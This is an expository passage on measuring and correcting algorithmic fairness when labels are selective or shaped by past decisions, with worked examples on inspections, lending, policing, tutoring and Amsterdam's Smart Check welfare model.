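Equal predictive values must hold separately for flagged and unflagged premises. Checking the flagged premises requires labels only for cases the agency is going to visit anyway, so missing labels do little harm, although overlooked violations still do. Checking the unflagged premises requires labels for those too. In the records, unflagged premises in A appear three times as likely to be in violation as those in B, but those in B are actually more likely to be in violation.

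Equalized odds needs the most labels, because its true positive rate counts every violator, including those nobody visited. Leaving out the unlabelled cases doesn't help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that a lender who measures the true positive rate only among accepted applicants will always find a gap of zero between groups. Every good borrower in that sample was accepted, so the rate is 100% in each group.

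The lender could fill in the missing labels with a second model's predictions. The paper's formula for the error this causes is simple when the measure is the gap between two groups' repayment rates:

measured gap = true gap + (r1 × e1 − r0 × e0).

Here r is the share of a group that the lender rejects, and e is how much the predictions overstate repayment, on average, among those rejected. If the lender rejects 60% of one group and 30% of the other, and the predictions for rejected applicants are 10 points too high in both groups, the measured gap is off by 3 points. So even predictions that are equally wrong for both groups can distort the comparison. A lender that trains its model to shrink the measured gap may only be exploiting this error.

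Calibration requires accurate labels at every score. Suppose the score in the two-group example is calibrated on the records, and all violations within a group are equally likely to be detected. A score of 0.12 then means a true violation rate of 20% in A and 60% in B. If the two detection rates were equal, all scores would be too low by the same factor, but comparisons between the groups would still be correct. Calibration still holds with selective labels if inspectors miss nothing, choose cases using only recorded features, and visit some premises of every kind.

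### When only the decisions change

A fairness result computed from labels that are complete and accurate at the time of the test can still be wrong a year later. Mishler and Dalmasso isolate this problem by assuming that the population and its response to each decision stay the same, so that the only change is in who gets the intervention.

A change in users' decisions is enough to produce concept shift, because it changes the observed outcome rate for people with the same features. A group's predictive values are averages of this observed rate over the people with a positive or a negative prediction, and its error rates are ratios of similar averages. All of these can therefore change, and by different amounts in each group. Demographic parity is unaffected, because the share of people with a positive prediction depends only on their features.

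Their example concerns loan applicants and whether they become homeowners. In group 0, 80% have high incomes, compared with 60% in group 1.

| Income | Lenders approve | Become homeowners without a loan | With a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| Low | 30% | 30% | 81% |

The last column follows from the assumption that a loan multiplies the odds by ten. Before the lenders use a predictor, 94% of high-income and 45% of low-income applicants in each group become homeowners.

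The first predictor uses only income. It predicts that high-income applicants will become homeowners and that low-income applicants won't. In both groups, the positive predictions are right 94% of the time and the negative predictions 55% of the time, so the predictor satisfies equal predictive values. Lenders then approve more low-income applicants in group 1, perhaps as affirmative action. If the approval rate for these applicants rises from 30% to 90%, the paper's parameters imply that 76% of them become homeowners. Negative predictions are then right only 24% of the time in group 1, but still 55% in group 0. Overall accuracy in group 1 falls from 78% to 66%.

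The second predictor uses a feature unrelated to income, loans or homes, and gives 31% of applicants a positive prediction. It satisfies equalized odds because, like a lottery, it selects applicants at the same rate regardless of their group or outcome. This time the lenders approve more of the group 1 applicants who have a positive prediction. If they approve all of them, group 1's false positive rate falls from 31% to 14% and its false negative rate from 69% to 65%, while group 0's rates stay the same.

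The example proves that this can happen, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in practice, because Mishler and Dalmasso chose the change in approvals by hand. The fairness measures also get worse while the lenders are giving more loans to the lower-income group, so a worse score does not necessarily mean worse treatment. Demographic parity stays unchanged only while the applicants and the model stay the same. If owners re-registered their takeaways as cafés, the share of each group that a model flags would change, and retraining would change it too.

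### Counterfactual versions of the criteria

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose replacing the observed outcome in each criterion with the outcome under a baseline decision, which is normally no intervention. For two groups, this gives:

- **Base rate parity:** the same share of each group would have the bad outcome without an intervention.
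- **Predictive parity:** among flagged people, this share is the same in both groups, and likewise among unflagged people.
- **Equalized odds:** the model flags the same share of those who would have the bad outcome without an intervention, and the same share of those who wouldn't.
- **Calibration:** of the people with a score of 0.3, 30% would have the bad outcome without an intervention.

New decisions don't change what would have happened without an intervention, so a model that meets these criteria before launch still meets them afterwards, as long as the population stays the same.

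Coston and colleagues give the example of a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get tutors. Suppose 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail an exam without help, and a model flags exactly those 60 pupils. The school tutors 20 of the flagged boys, who then pass. The model had flagged 20 of the 90 boys who pass, so its false positive rate is 22% for boys, compared with zero for girls. Measured on observed outcomes, the model looks biased against boys, although it correctly predicted who would fail without help.

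The opposite error is more dangerous, because a model can look fair while missing more of the people who need help in the group with greater need. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulate a school district where 40% of a minority group and 20% of the majority would fail without a tutor. The district already gives tutors to 60% of the minority pupils who need one and 40% of the majority pupils who do. A new model satisfies equalized odds on observed outcomes, flagging 80% of pupils who fail and 10% of those who pass in both groups. If tutoring always works, the model flags only 38% of the minority pupils who need a tutor and 52% of the majority pupils who do. If the district tutored exactly the flagged pupils, the share of minority pupils in need who get a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%.

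The arithmetic is the same as in the two-group example. A pupil who passes thanks to a tutor has the label 0, just like a violator whom no inspector caught, so successful tutoring affects the labels in the same way as a low detection rate. The "detection rates" here are 40% and 60%, the shares of needy pupils who got no tutor and failed. As in the earlier example, the simulation assumes that flags depend only on the recorded label and the group. The model misses more needy pupils when the tutoring works better.

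To compute the counterfactual measures, an evaluator needs the same conditions as for predicting the outcome without an intervention: no effect of one case on another, no unrecorded reasons behind both decision and outcome, and some untreated people of every kind. Coston and colleagues then use a doubly robust estimator. It starts with a modelled risk s for each person. For those who got no intervention, it adds a correction based on the actual outcome y:

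s + (y − s) / (1 − π),

where π is the person's chance of an intervention. Someone with a modelled risk of 0.3 and a 75% chance of help, who got none and had the bad outcome, counts as 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.25 = 3.1. This person stands in for similar people who did get help. The average is right in large samples if either the model of risk or the model of decisions is right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.

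Coston and colleagues also prove that a model fair on observed outcomes is fair in the counterfactual sense only if certain terms balance. One set of conditions that guarantees this balance includes equal treatment rates in both groups for people at equal risk. To test what happens when treatment rates differ, they simulated 100,000 cases. The two groups had identical risks without treatment, but 71% of one group and only 40% of the other got treatment. At first, the model's counterfactual error rates were the same for both groups. A standard method then equalized the observed error rates, which harmed the group that was already getting less treatment. Its counterfactual false negative rate rose to 64%, while the other group's rose to 58%. The counterfactual false positive rates became 34% and 30%, respectively. These rates average the model's scores without applying a threshold.

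They also applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where the outcome was a new referral within six months. A model that predicted the risk of a new referral if a call was not investigated seemed badly calibrated by race when checked against observed outcomes, because Black families were more likely to be investigated and investigation reduces later referrals. By the doubly robust estimate, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the county's files, with over 1,000 features per call, include everything the call screeners acted on.

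Counterfactual criteria correct for the effects of interventions but not for faulty records. A new referral happens only if somebody calls the hotline, and callers may report some families more often than others at the same level of danger. In the example with detection rates of 60% and 20%, nobody intervened, so a check of counterfactual equalized odds on the records would pass, just as the ordinary check did.

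### Adjusting a model on a censored sample

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that adjusting the thresholds until error rates match can preserve old prejudice, even if the model's scores are correct for everyone.

Suppose the creditworthy applicants in two groups have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. The lender has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted in the past, who were those scoring above 20 in group A and above 60 in group B. A developer now sets cut-offs of 40 for A and 70 for B, so that 75% of the creditworthy borrowers on file pass in each group. The new rule accepts 60% of all creditworthy applicants in A but only 30% in B.

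A single cut-off of 50 would have accepted half of the creditworthy applicants in each group. But among the creditworthy applicants on file, it would have accepted 62.5% in A and all of those in B. It would have looked biased in favour of B, and the usual adjustment would have been to raise the cut-off for B.

Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The lender used to accept riskier-looking applicants from group A but only the safest-looking ones from group B, so the borrowers on file from B are unusually likely to repay. They prove that if this difference is large enough over the relevant range of scores, every adjusted rule with cut-offs in that range disadvantages the group the old policy treated more harshly. The developer can't check this condition without some information about the people who are not on file.

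They tested this on New York's "stop, question and frisk" records. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by precinct and race. In the reweighted records, the model would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

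The records include the officer's reasons for suspicion, which exist only for people who were stopped. To reweight the data, Kallus and Zhou assume that, within a precinct and racial group, other residents would give officers these reasons as often as the people they stopped did. This is hard to believe, because officers presumably stopped people partly for these reasons. The figures are therefore better evidence that the adjustment fails to carry over to the city than of how large each gap would be.

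### Comparing hit rates

An evaluator who suspects a problem can start with the cases the agency did check. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how often decisions succeed in each group. If searches of minority drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police may be searching minority drivers on weaker evidence.

This test is flawed because a hit rate averages over everyone searched, while a double standard concerns the marginal case, the driver whom officers only just decided to search. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example. In it, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers apply the same rule to everyone, searching any driver whose chance is at least 10%, but the hit rate is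 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers.

The test can also indicate discrimination against the wrong group. Simoiu and colleagues describe two situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first, officers search red drivers when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers. Both situations produce the same rates because officers in the second can more easily tell guilty and innocent blue drivers apart.

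Their alternative, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. To do this, it assumes that differences in risk between racial groups follow a common pattern across police departments. Using data on 4.5 million stops in North Carolina, they found that the simple hit-rate test could give misleading results in practice. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) uses the threshold test nationwide, and *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) puts the number of stops analysed in the tens of millions.

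Unlike an evaluator of police searches, an agency that follows a model's ranking knows its own cut-off. It can therefore compare hit rates among the premises just above the cut-off in each group, although with 100 visits a year there will be few of them. The comparison still depends on what inspectors notice and write down, and it leaves out premises the model didn't flag. In the two-group example, perfect inspections of the flagged premises would give hit rates of 42% and 24%, which might suggest that the agency is too quick to flag group B. Those inspections would not find the 86 violators in B that the model missed.

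### Outside sources and sensitivity analysis

To learn about unrecorded violations, an evaluator needs data that doesn't depend on the agency's own choices, such as a survey of victims or the random inspections discussed later. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. If the surveys are right, an offence is more than twice as likely to lead to an arrest when the offender is Black. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing differs much less between groups.

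A survey gives violation rates for groups but doesn't label individuals, so it can't directly give the true positive rate. It can still show that a system only appears to meet a fairness measure. If a survey found equal violation rates in the two-group example, the unequal numbers of flags alone would show that equalized odds fails.

Without a good outside source, the evaluator can run a sensitivity analysis to find how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. In the two-group example, suppose the evaluator knows the detection rates but not which unrecorded premises are in violation. The model flagged 47 unrecorded premises in A and 49 in B. Between 0 and 40 of those in A could be violators, and between 0 and 49 of those in B. So the true positive rate is between 30% and 70% in A, and between 10% and 59% in B. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't be sure which group's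 violators the model misses more often.

Fogliato and colleagues derive limits of this kind and apply them to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS made more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for white defendants. A common reply was that these gaps only reflect different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that there are no false arrests and that only white defendants reoffend without being caught. If 12% of white defendants did so, both groups would have the same reoffending rate. But for most ways of dividing these hidden reoffenders between high and low scores, the gaps in error rates would be larger than ProPublica measured.

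Under these assumptions, at least one of the two gaps, in false positive rates or in false negative rates, is larger than it appears, and this result doesn't depend on the 12%. For the true false positive gap to be no larger than the measured one, COMPAS must have rated at most 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk, while for the false negative gap it must have rated at least 52% of them as high risk, and both can't be true. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) counts this analysis among the earliest sensitivity analyses in the field and develops a causal version that covers other kinds of data bias.

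Regulators face the same uncertainty. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and under US employment law it matters whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* warns that answers based only on observed outcomes may be wrong, but finds that some conclusions hold whatever the missing labels are. If the current algorithm is an inefficient compromise between accuracy and fairness under every possible set of missing labels, the paper's method constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. Fairness here means demographic parity, which can be measured without labels. For fairness criteria that require labels, the paper estimates the trade-off with accuracy by assuming that officials chose cases using only recorded features and that every kind of case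 had some chance of receiving a label.

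## What happens to debiasing methods when the model is retrained

A debiasing method that uses labels depends on an assumption about how recorded labels differ from true ones. A developer might assume that inspectors find a third as many violations in one group as in another, or that both groups break the rules equally often. Retraining can make a correct assumption false, because the corrected model changes where inspectors go and therefore what they record.

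### A weight that expires

Suppose two groups of 1,000 premises each contain 100 violators. Inspectors spend 75% of their time on group A and detect 60% of the violators there, compared with 20% in group B. The agency discovers the difference in detection rates and gives each recorded violation in B a weight of 3 in training. The weighted total is then 60 for each group, so the new model correctly rates them as equally risky.

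The agency then starts to move inspectors to B. Suppose that each year it goes 60% of the way from the current split to the one the scores imply, and that detection is proportional to inspectors' time. Every December it retrains the model on that year's records, still with a weight of 3.

| Year | A's share of inspectors | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | B after weighting | B's apparent risk relative to A | Correct weight |
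|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60 | 20 | 60 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 48 | 32 | 96 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 35 | 45 | 134 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 30% | 24 | 56 | 168 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

In year 2 the detection rate in A is only 1.5 times the rate in B, but the weight is still 3, so B looks twice as risky as A. The agency then uses the scores to send more inspectors to B, finds more violations there, and gives those a weight of 3 too. By year 4 the bias against B is larger than the original bias against A.

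Keeping old records would slow this down. If the agency pooled the first two years, the weighted totals would be 108 and 156, and B would look 1.4 times as risky.

### Weights calculated from the records

The usual reweighting method, from Kamiran and Calders, doesn't use a fixed number. It calculates a weight for each combination of group and label:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both.

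In year 1, 4% of all premises are recorded violators, and 1% of all premises are recorded violators in B. Half the premises are in B, so a recorded violator there gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 2. A recorded violator in A gets 0.67, so the ratio is still 3. With the year 2 records, the weights would be 1.25 in B and 0.83 in A, and the ratio would fall to 1.5, as it should.

Recalculating the weights solves the problem here, but only because the two groups have equal violation rates. The formula makes the weighted rates equal even when the true rates differ. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulates that situation with accurate labels. In one set-up, a minority group made up 20% of the data and had the outcome 13.5% of the time, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between the groups, but about three-quarters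 of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority group. The share of that group's cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show that reweighting can help or harm. If doctors under-record cases in a minority group because they screen its members less, reweighting may partly correct the records. If the group really has more cases and doctors record them all, reweighting hides some of them. A hospital could move from the first situation to the second by retraining. The corrected model would prompt more screening, the records would become more accurate, and reweighting would then start to lower the group's predicted risk.

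A more elaborate version comes from Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They imagine somebody who tries to label cases accurately but has a bias. The true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as possible given a certain amount of bias. (They measure closeness with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) If the criterion is demographic parity and the protected group makes up a share Z of the population, it follows that

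true odds = recorded odds × e^(λ(1/Z − 1)) inside the group, and recorded odds × e^(−λ) outside it.

A single number, λ, therefore describes the whole bias. The method starts with a guess for λ, trains a model, checks whether the model selects both groups at the same rate, then adjusts λ and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right λ, training on weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of cases. The method doesn't change the labels, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

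Overlooked violations don't quite fit this description. If inspectors detect 20% of violations, premises with a true risk of 2% have a recorded rate of 0.4%, and multiplying the odds by 5 raises it back to 2%. But premises with a true risk of 50% have a recorded rate of 10%, and the same correction raises it only to 36%. The method works well where violations are rare but underestimates the risk of the riskiest premises in the group with poor detection.

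Retraining adds two problems. First, the person writing the labels may now see the model's score, so the model's errors can carry over into the labels, and a single number per group may no longer describe the labeling errors. Second, reweighting can't correct for premises that nobody visited, because they have no records to weight.

### Fairness constraints during training

A fairness constraint usually reduces accuracy on the training data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that if the data are biased, the constraint can make the model more accurate on the true labels.

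Suppose the best possible hiring rule picks the same share of groups A and B, and that 80% of the people it picks and 20% of those it rejects are qualified. In the past, managers marked 80% of the qualified people in B as unqualified, at random, and made no such mistakes in A. Only 16% of the people in B whom the best rule would pick are then labeled qualified, so a model trained on these labels in the ordinary way rejects everyone in B.

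The equal opportunity constraint requires the model to select the same share of the people recorded as qualified in each group. The best rule meets this constraint on the biased records because managers marked people down at random, so those in B still recorded as qualified are a representative sample of all qualified people in B. Under the constraint, a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, where the labels are accurate and rejecting everyone causes many more errors. If A is large enough, the best rule has the lowest error of any rule that meets the constraint.

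Let r be B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best rule (here 20%), and ν the share of qualified people in B whom managers mark down. The constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

When B is a quarter of the population, the left side is 0.28, so the method works. When B is half, the left side is −0.04, and the lowest-error rule rejects everyone in both groups. With groups of equal size, this happens once managers mark down more than 75% of B's qualified people.

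The records can also be biased because qualified people from B are missing from them altogether. Blum and Stangl compare which methods can recover the best rule under each kind of bias:

| Method | Qualified people missing | Qualified people marked down | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Equalized odds | Yes, within limits | No | No |
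| Reweighting group B | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails in the second column because it also compares false positives. In B, some of the people the best rule picks look like false positives only because a manager marked them down. In the last column, the "both" case allows unqualified people to be missing from the data too. The two biases can then cancel out in the totals, so reweighting corrects nothing. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result for equal opportunity to any data distribution and any class of models, provided the most accurate model in the class is fair and robust.

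All of this depends on the errors being random among the qualified people in B. That may be roughly true of old files, but not once the firm learns only about the people its model picks. Like the lender that measured only its accepted applicants, the firm then finds a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so the constraint no longer has any effect.

Valdrighi and colleagues saw this in their experiments for *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. In simulated lending, they ran three methods designed to maintain equal opportunity over time but which measure it only among accepted applicants. The actual gap between the groups' true positive rates averaged between 0.30 and 0.41. A method that only maximised profit had a gap of 0.38.

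### Separate thresholds for each group

Methods that set a separate threshold for each group assume that the recorded scores and outcomes describe the people the thresholds will apply to.

In the earlier example, a lender had scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Cut-offs of 40 for group A and 70 for group B passed 75% of the creditworthy people on file in each group, but only 60% of all creditworthy applicants in A and 30% in B.

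A year later the lender repeats the process. Its new file contains only people who scored above 40 in A and above 70 in B. To pass 75% of the creditworthy people on file in each group, it sets the cut-offs at 55 for A and 77.5 for B, which accept 45% and 22.5% of all creditworthy applicants in those groups. The measured rates are equal again, but creditworthy applicants in B are still half as likely to be accepted as those in A. This two-to-one ratio persists in every round, whatever pass rate the lender picks, because the file never includes people below the old cut-offs.

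### Loans that change credit scores and users who leave

Even with complete labels, applying a fairness constraint in each round may not make the groups more equal over time. Valdrighi and colleagues credit this finding to Liu and co-authors (2018) and D'Amour and co-authors (2020), and explain that it occurs because decisions change people's circumstances.

Their own lending simulation can show when a constraint would help. Applicants have a credit score from 1 to 10. An accepted applicant's score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after a default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. The lender gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default, so it wants to accept only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

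If repaying a loan raises an applicant's score by one point and defaulting lowers it by one, a loan to someone with a chance α of repaying changes their score by 2α − 1 points on average, which is positive when α is above 50%. Suppose a fairness constraint makes the lender accept more people from the poorer group. If they have a 60% chance of repaying, the lender loses money but their scores rise by 0.2 points on average. If they have a 40% chance, their scores fall by 0.2 points on average and the group ends up further behind. If a default lowered the score by two points instead of one, the break-even chance would be 67%, and even the scores of applicants with a 60% chance would fall on average. The lender could also meet the constraint by accepting fewer people from the richer group, which would not help the poorer group.

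Hashimoto et al. (2018) studied a different response, in which people who get poor predictions stop using the system, leaving later models with even less data about them. According to Wyllie et al., the remedy in that work is distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model for whichever group is worst off and doesn't need data on who belongs to which group.

Training for the worst-off group would help in the earlier example, where 70% of users need the model's number to be 1 and 30% need it to be 0. Ordinary training gives 0.7, with a squared loss of 0.09 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority, so mostly minority users leave. Training for the worst-off group gives 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 for both. If people leave at a rate that depends on their loss, the mix of users stays at 70 to 30. However, the majority's loss almost triples. Wyllie and colleagues object that the worst-off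 group in the data may not be the group that has suffered discrimination. The method can also keep a model from settling, as Jin and colleagues' example showed.

### Remedies tested inside a loop

The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) tried several remedies in its policing simulations. It concludes that correcting the historical crime data alone did not seem very effective, while regularisation had some success, though the report's discussion gives no figures for either. The first result is to be expected, because correcting the data can at best provide accurate records to start from, and FRA's earthquake model overestimated crime in the top districts even when it started from accurate records.

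Regularisation adds a penalty to training that discourages extreme predictions, which might help limit feedback. Suppose each district's recorded rate rises by s for each unit of its score, as in the earlier deterrence example. With s = 0.5, retraining eventually doubles the differences between districts. If the agency pulls every score halfway towards the city average, the differences settle at 0.67 times their original size. With s = 1.2, the differences would grow until the agency ran out of patrols, but the same adjustment makes them settle at 1.25 times their original size. The adjustment shrinks real differences as well as false ones, so the agency also sends too few patrols to places that really have more crime. FRA likewise warns that the strength of the penalty needs close scrutiny.

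Wyllie and colleagues also tested a sampling method in their chains of classifiers. For every training batch, the method draws a pool of images 25% larger than the batch (33% for one dataset). It fills equal quotas for each combination of group and label as far as the pool allows, then makes up any shortfall with random images from the rest.

The method significantly reduced the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds on two datasets of coloured digits and one of celebrity faces. It did not improve fairness on FairFace, a dataset of faces from seven racial groups. The generative model that supplied the images produced too few usable faces from six of those groups to fill the quotas. On one of the digit datasets, the equalized odds gap began to grow after 15 generations while the demographic parity gap kept shrinking. The method helped much less when half the training data were real,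 because the problem was smaller to begin with.

The quotas balance who is in the data, but the labels still come from the previous classifier. Wyllie and colleagues point out that the method may select the same minority images again and again, giving each more chances to be mislabeled.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* deals with the missing labels directly, by filling them in with a second model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays below a tolerance ω if two conditions hold. When the measure is the gap in repayment rates or in the accuracy of decisions, they are:

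- the measured gap is at most ω/2
- r1 × e1 + r0 × e0 is at most ω/2.

As in the earlier formula, r is a group's rejection rate, but e is now an upper limit on the size of the average prediction error among those rejected. With a tolerance of 0.05 and rejection rates of 60% and 30%, predictions for rejected people could be off by at most 2.8 percentage points on average in each group. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter.

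The lender can't observe e, so it estimates the limit from people it accepted in any earlier round, weighting them to resemble the people it now rejects. This requires that everyone it might reject had some chance of being accepted before. The limit gets tighter with more data and when accepted and rejected applicants are more alike. The proposed algorithm therefore penalises the lender both for a large measured gap and for separating accepted from rejected applicants too sharply.

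| Simulation and fairness measure | Maximising profit only | Fairness method that sees every label | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, equal opportunity | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bail, equal accuracy | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| School admission, equal qualification | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The numbers are the average true gaps. In lending, the new method closed almost the whole gap and earned 23% less than the profit-maximising lender. It earned more than the method given every label because it accepted riskier applicants. In the school simulation, no method reached the 0.05 target because pupils' qualifications depended mostly on where they started, and admissions could do little to change that.

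In another lending test, too strong a penalty for separating the groups made the lender accept so many people that the gap in accuracy grew, because the groups weren't equally likely to repay. Training the method took 500,000 decisions per run, which would take about 250 years at an agency that decides on about 2,000 premises a year. A simulation can make that many in about 16 to 22 minutes, but building it requires knowing how people respond to decisions. The proofs also assume that these responses don't change over time.

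### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a debiased model, Smart Check, on real welfare applicants. The model scored each application to decide whether an investigator should look into it. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include gender, nationality or age. The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of every group.

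The first version failed this test, so the city reweighted the training data. Among applicants whose cases had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other applicants. The reweighted model then ran on live applications for a few months in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the results, using figures the city calculated for the journalists.

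| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without a model | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested on 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. The city stopped the project in November 2023 and went back to using caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

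A feedback loop through the training data can't explain the reversal. Such a loop would require the city to retrain the model on cases the model had influenced, and neither account mentions this. The reweighted model was trained on the same old investigations as the first one. An earlier loop may have affected those investigations, since Amsterdam once used an older scoring system, the Fraud Scorecard, whose inputs included gender and neighbourhood. But any bias that system left in the data was present in both the tests and the pilot.

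A mismatch between the training data and real applicants better explains the extra investigations. In the training data, more than half the cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model's threshold of 0.56 was too low for the real population, and that raising it would have fixed this part of the problem.

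The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The weights could have overcorrected for nationality, if the link between nationality and errors was weaker among live applicants than in the old files. But the city made no correction for sex, and that gap reversed too, so something else must have differed between the test and the pilot. The applicants may have changed in the year or more between them, and so may the people judging the flagged cases. In the first test, experts re-examined applications with no consequences for anyone, while in the pilot, according to the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register, enforcement staff checked applications that the model had just flagged. Staff who knew about the flag may have judged some groups differently. That would be an example of the judgement route, though it could not yet have affected a later model.

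Chance may also have played a part, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from women. A 22% higher rate of wrong flags for women could easily be luck if the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, but luck would be an unlikely explanation if it wrongly flagged 20%. Lighthouse Reports calls the decline in the model's performance difficult to attribute, which seems right. The Smart Check pilot shows that a correction can fail when first used on new cases, but the model hadn't yet been retrained, so the pilot isn't evidence about what retraining does.

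### Corrections that stay up to date

Debiasing works best when an agency can measure the bias again before each round of training. In the first example, the agency knows that its inspectors spend 60% of their time in A and 40% in B in year 2, so the right weight for B's records is 60/40 = 1.5. The weighted records are then 48 and 48, and the next model again rates the groups as equal. Ensign and colleagues' filter for police records uses the same principle. The weighting would work just as well if the true rates differed, because the weight depends on the inspectors' time and not on an assumption about how many violators each group has.

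The measurement has to be current. Suppose that each year the agency uses the weight that was right a year earlier and fully adopts the split of inspectors implied by the scores. After a correct start, A's share of inspectors would be 75%, 50%, 25%, 25%, 50% and 75% in successive years, and the cycle would then repeat. If the agency moves only part of the way each year, the swings gradually fade.

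Time logs are enough to set the weights only if detection is proportional to time. It often isn't, because each extra visit finds fewer new violations. In the earlier patrol example, ten patrols caught 65% of offences and one caught 10%, so the right weight is 6.5, and a weight of 10 would overcorrect. Logs also don't show whether inspectors judge the two groups by the same standard.

To check those things, the agency needs some labels that don't depend on its model, which FRA calls a "clean" source of fresh data. It also needs enough of them. With 200 random inspections in each group and a true violation rate of 10%, the estimated ratio between the groups would typically be off by about 30%. In year 2 of the example, using no weight would make B look a third less risky than A, so a correction based on those 400 inspections would be hardly better than none. It would still be much better than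 the expired weight, which made B look twice as risky.

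## Random inspections and other ways to obtain valid labels

An agency can get labels that don't depend on its model by randomly choosing some of the premises it inspects. A premises whose risk the model underestimates then has the same chance of being chosen this way as any other. If the agency also records each premises' chance of selection, it can combine these visits with its targeted ones to estimate the violation rate for all premises, including those it never visited.

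In the earlier example, the model gave bakeries a score of 4%, although 30% were in violation, and inspectors never visited them. If the agency had sent inspectors to five randomly chosen bakeries in the first year, they would have had an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one violation. One violation in five visits would raise the bakeries' score to 20%, which would usually be enough to put them on the next year's list. Five visits give a poor estimate of the violation rate, but the agency only needs to learn that 4% is far too low.

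### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

Suppose the agency keeps 80 of its 100 yearly visits for the highest-scoring premises and draws the other 20 at random from the remaining 1,920. The labelling probability is 1 for the top 80 and 20/1,920, or 1/96, for the rest. Inspectors find 32 violations on the targeted visits and one on the random visits. With inverse probability weighting, the one random violation stands for 96, and the estimated violation rate is

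(32 × 1 + 1 × 96) / 2,000 = 6.4%.

Without weights, the agency would see violations on 33% of its visits. In general, with N premises, labels y and labelling probabilities p, the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of y/p over the visited premises.

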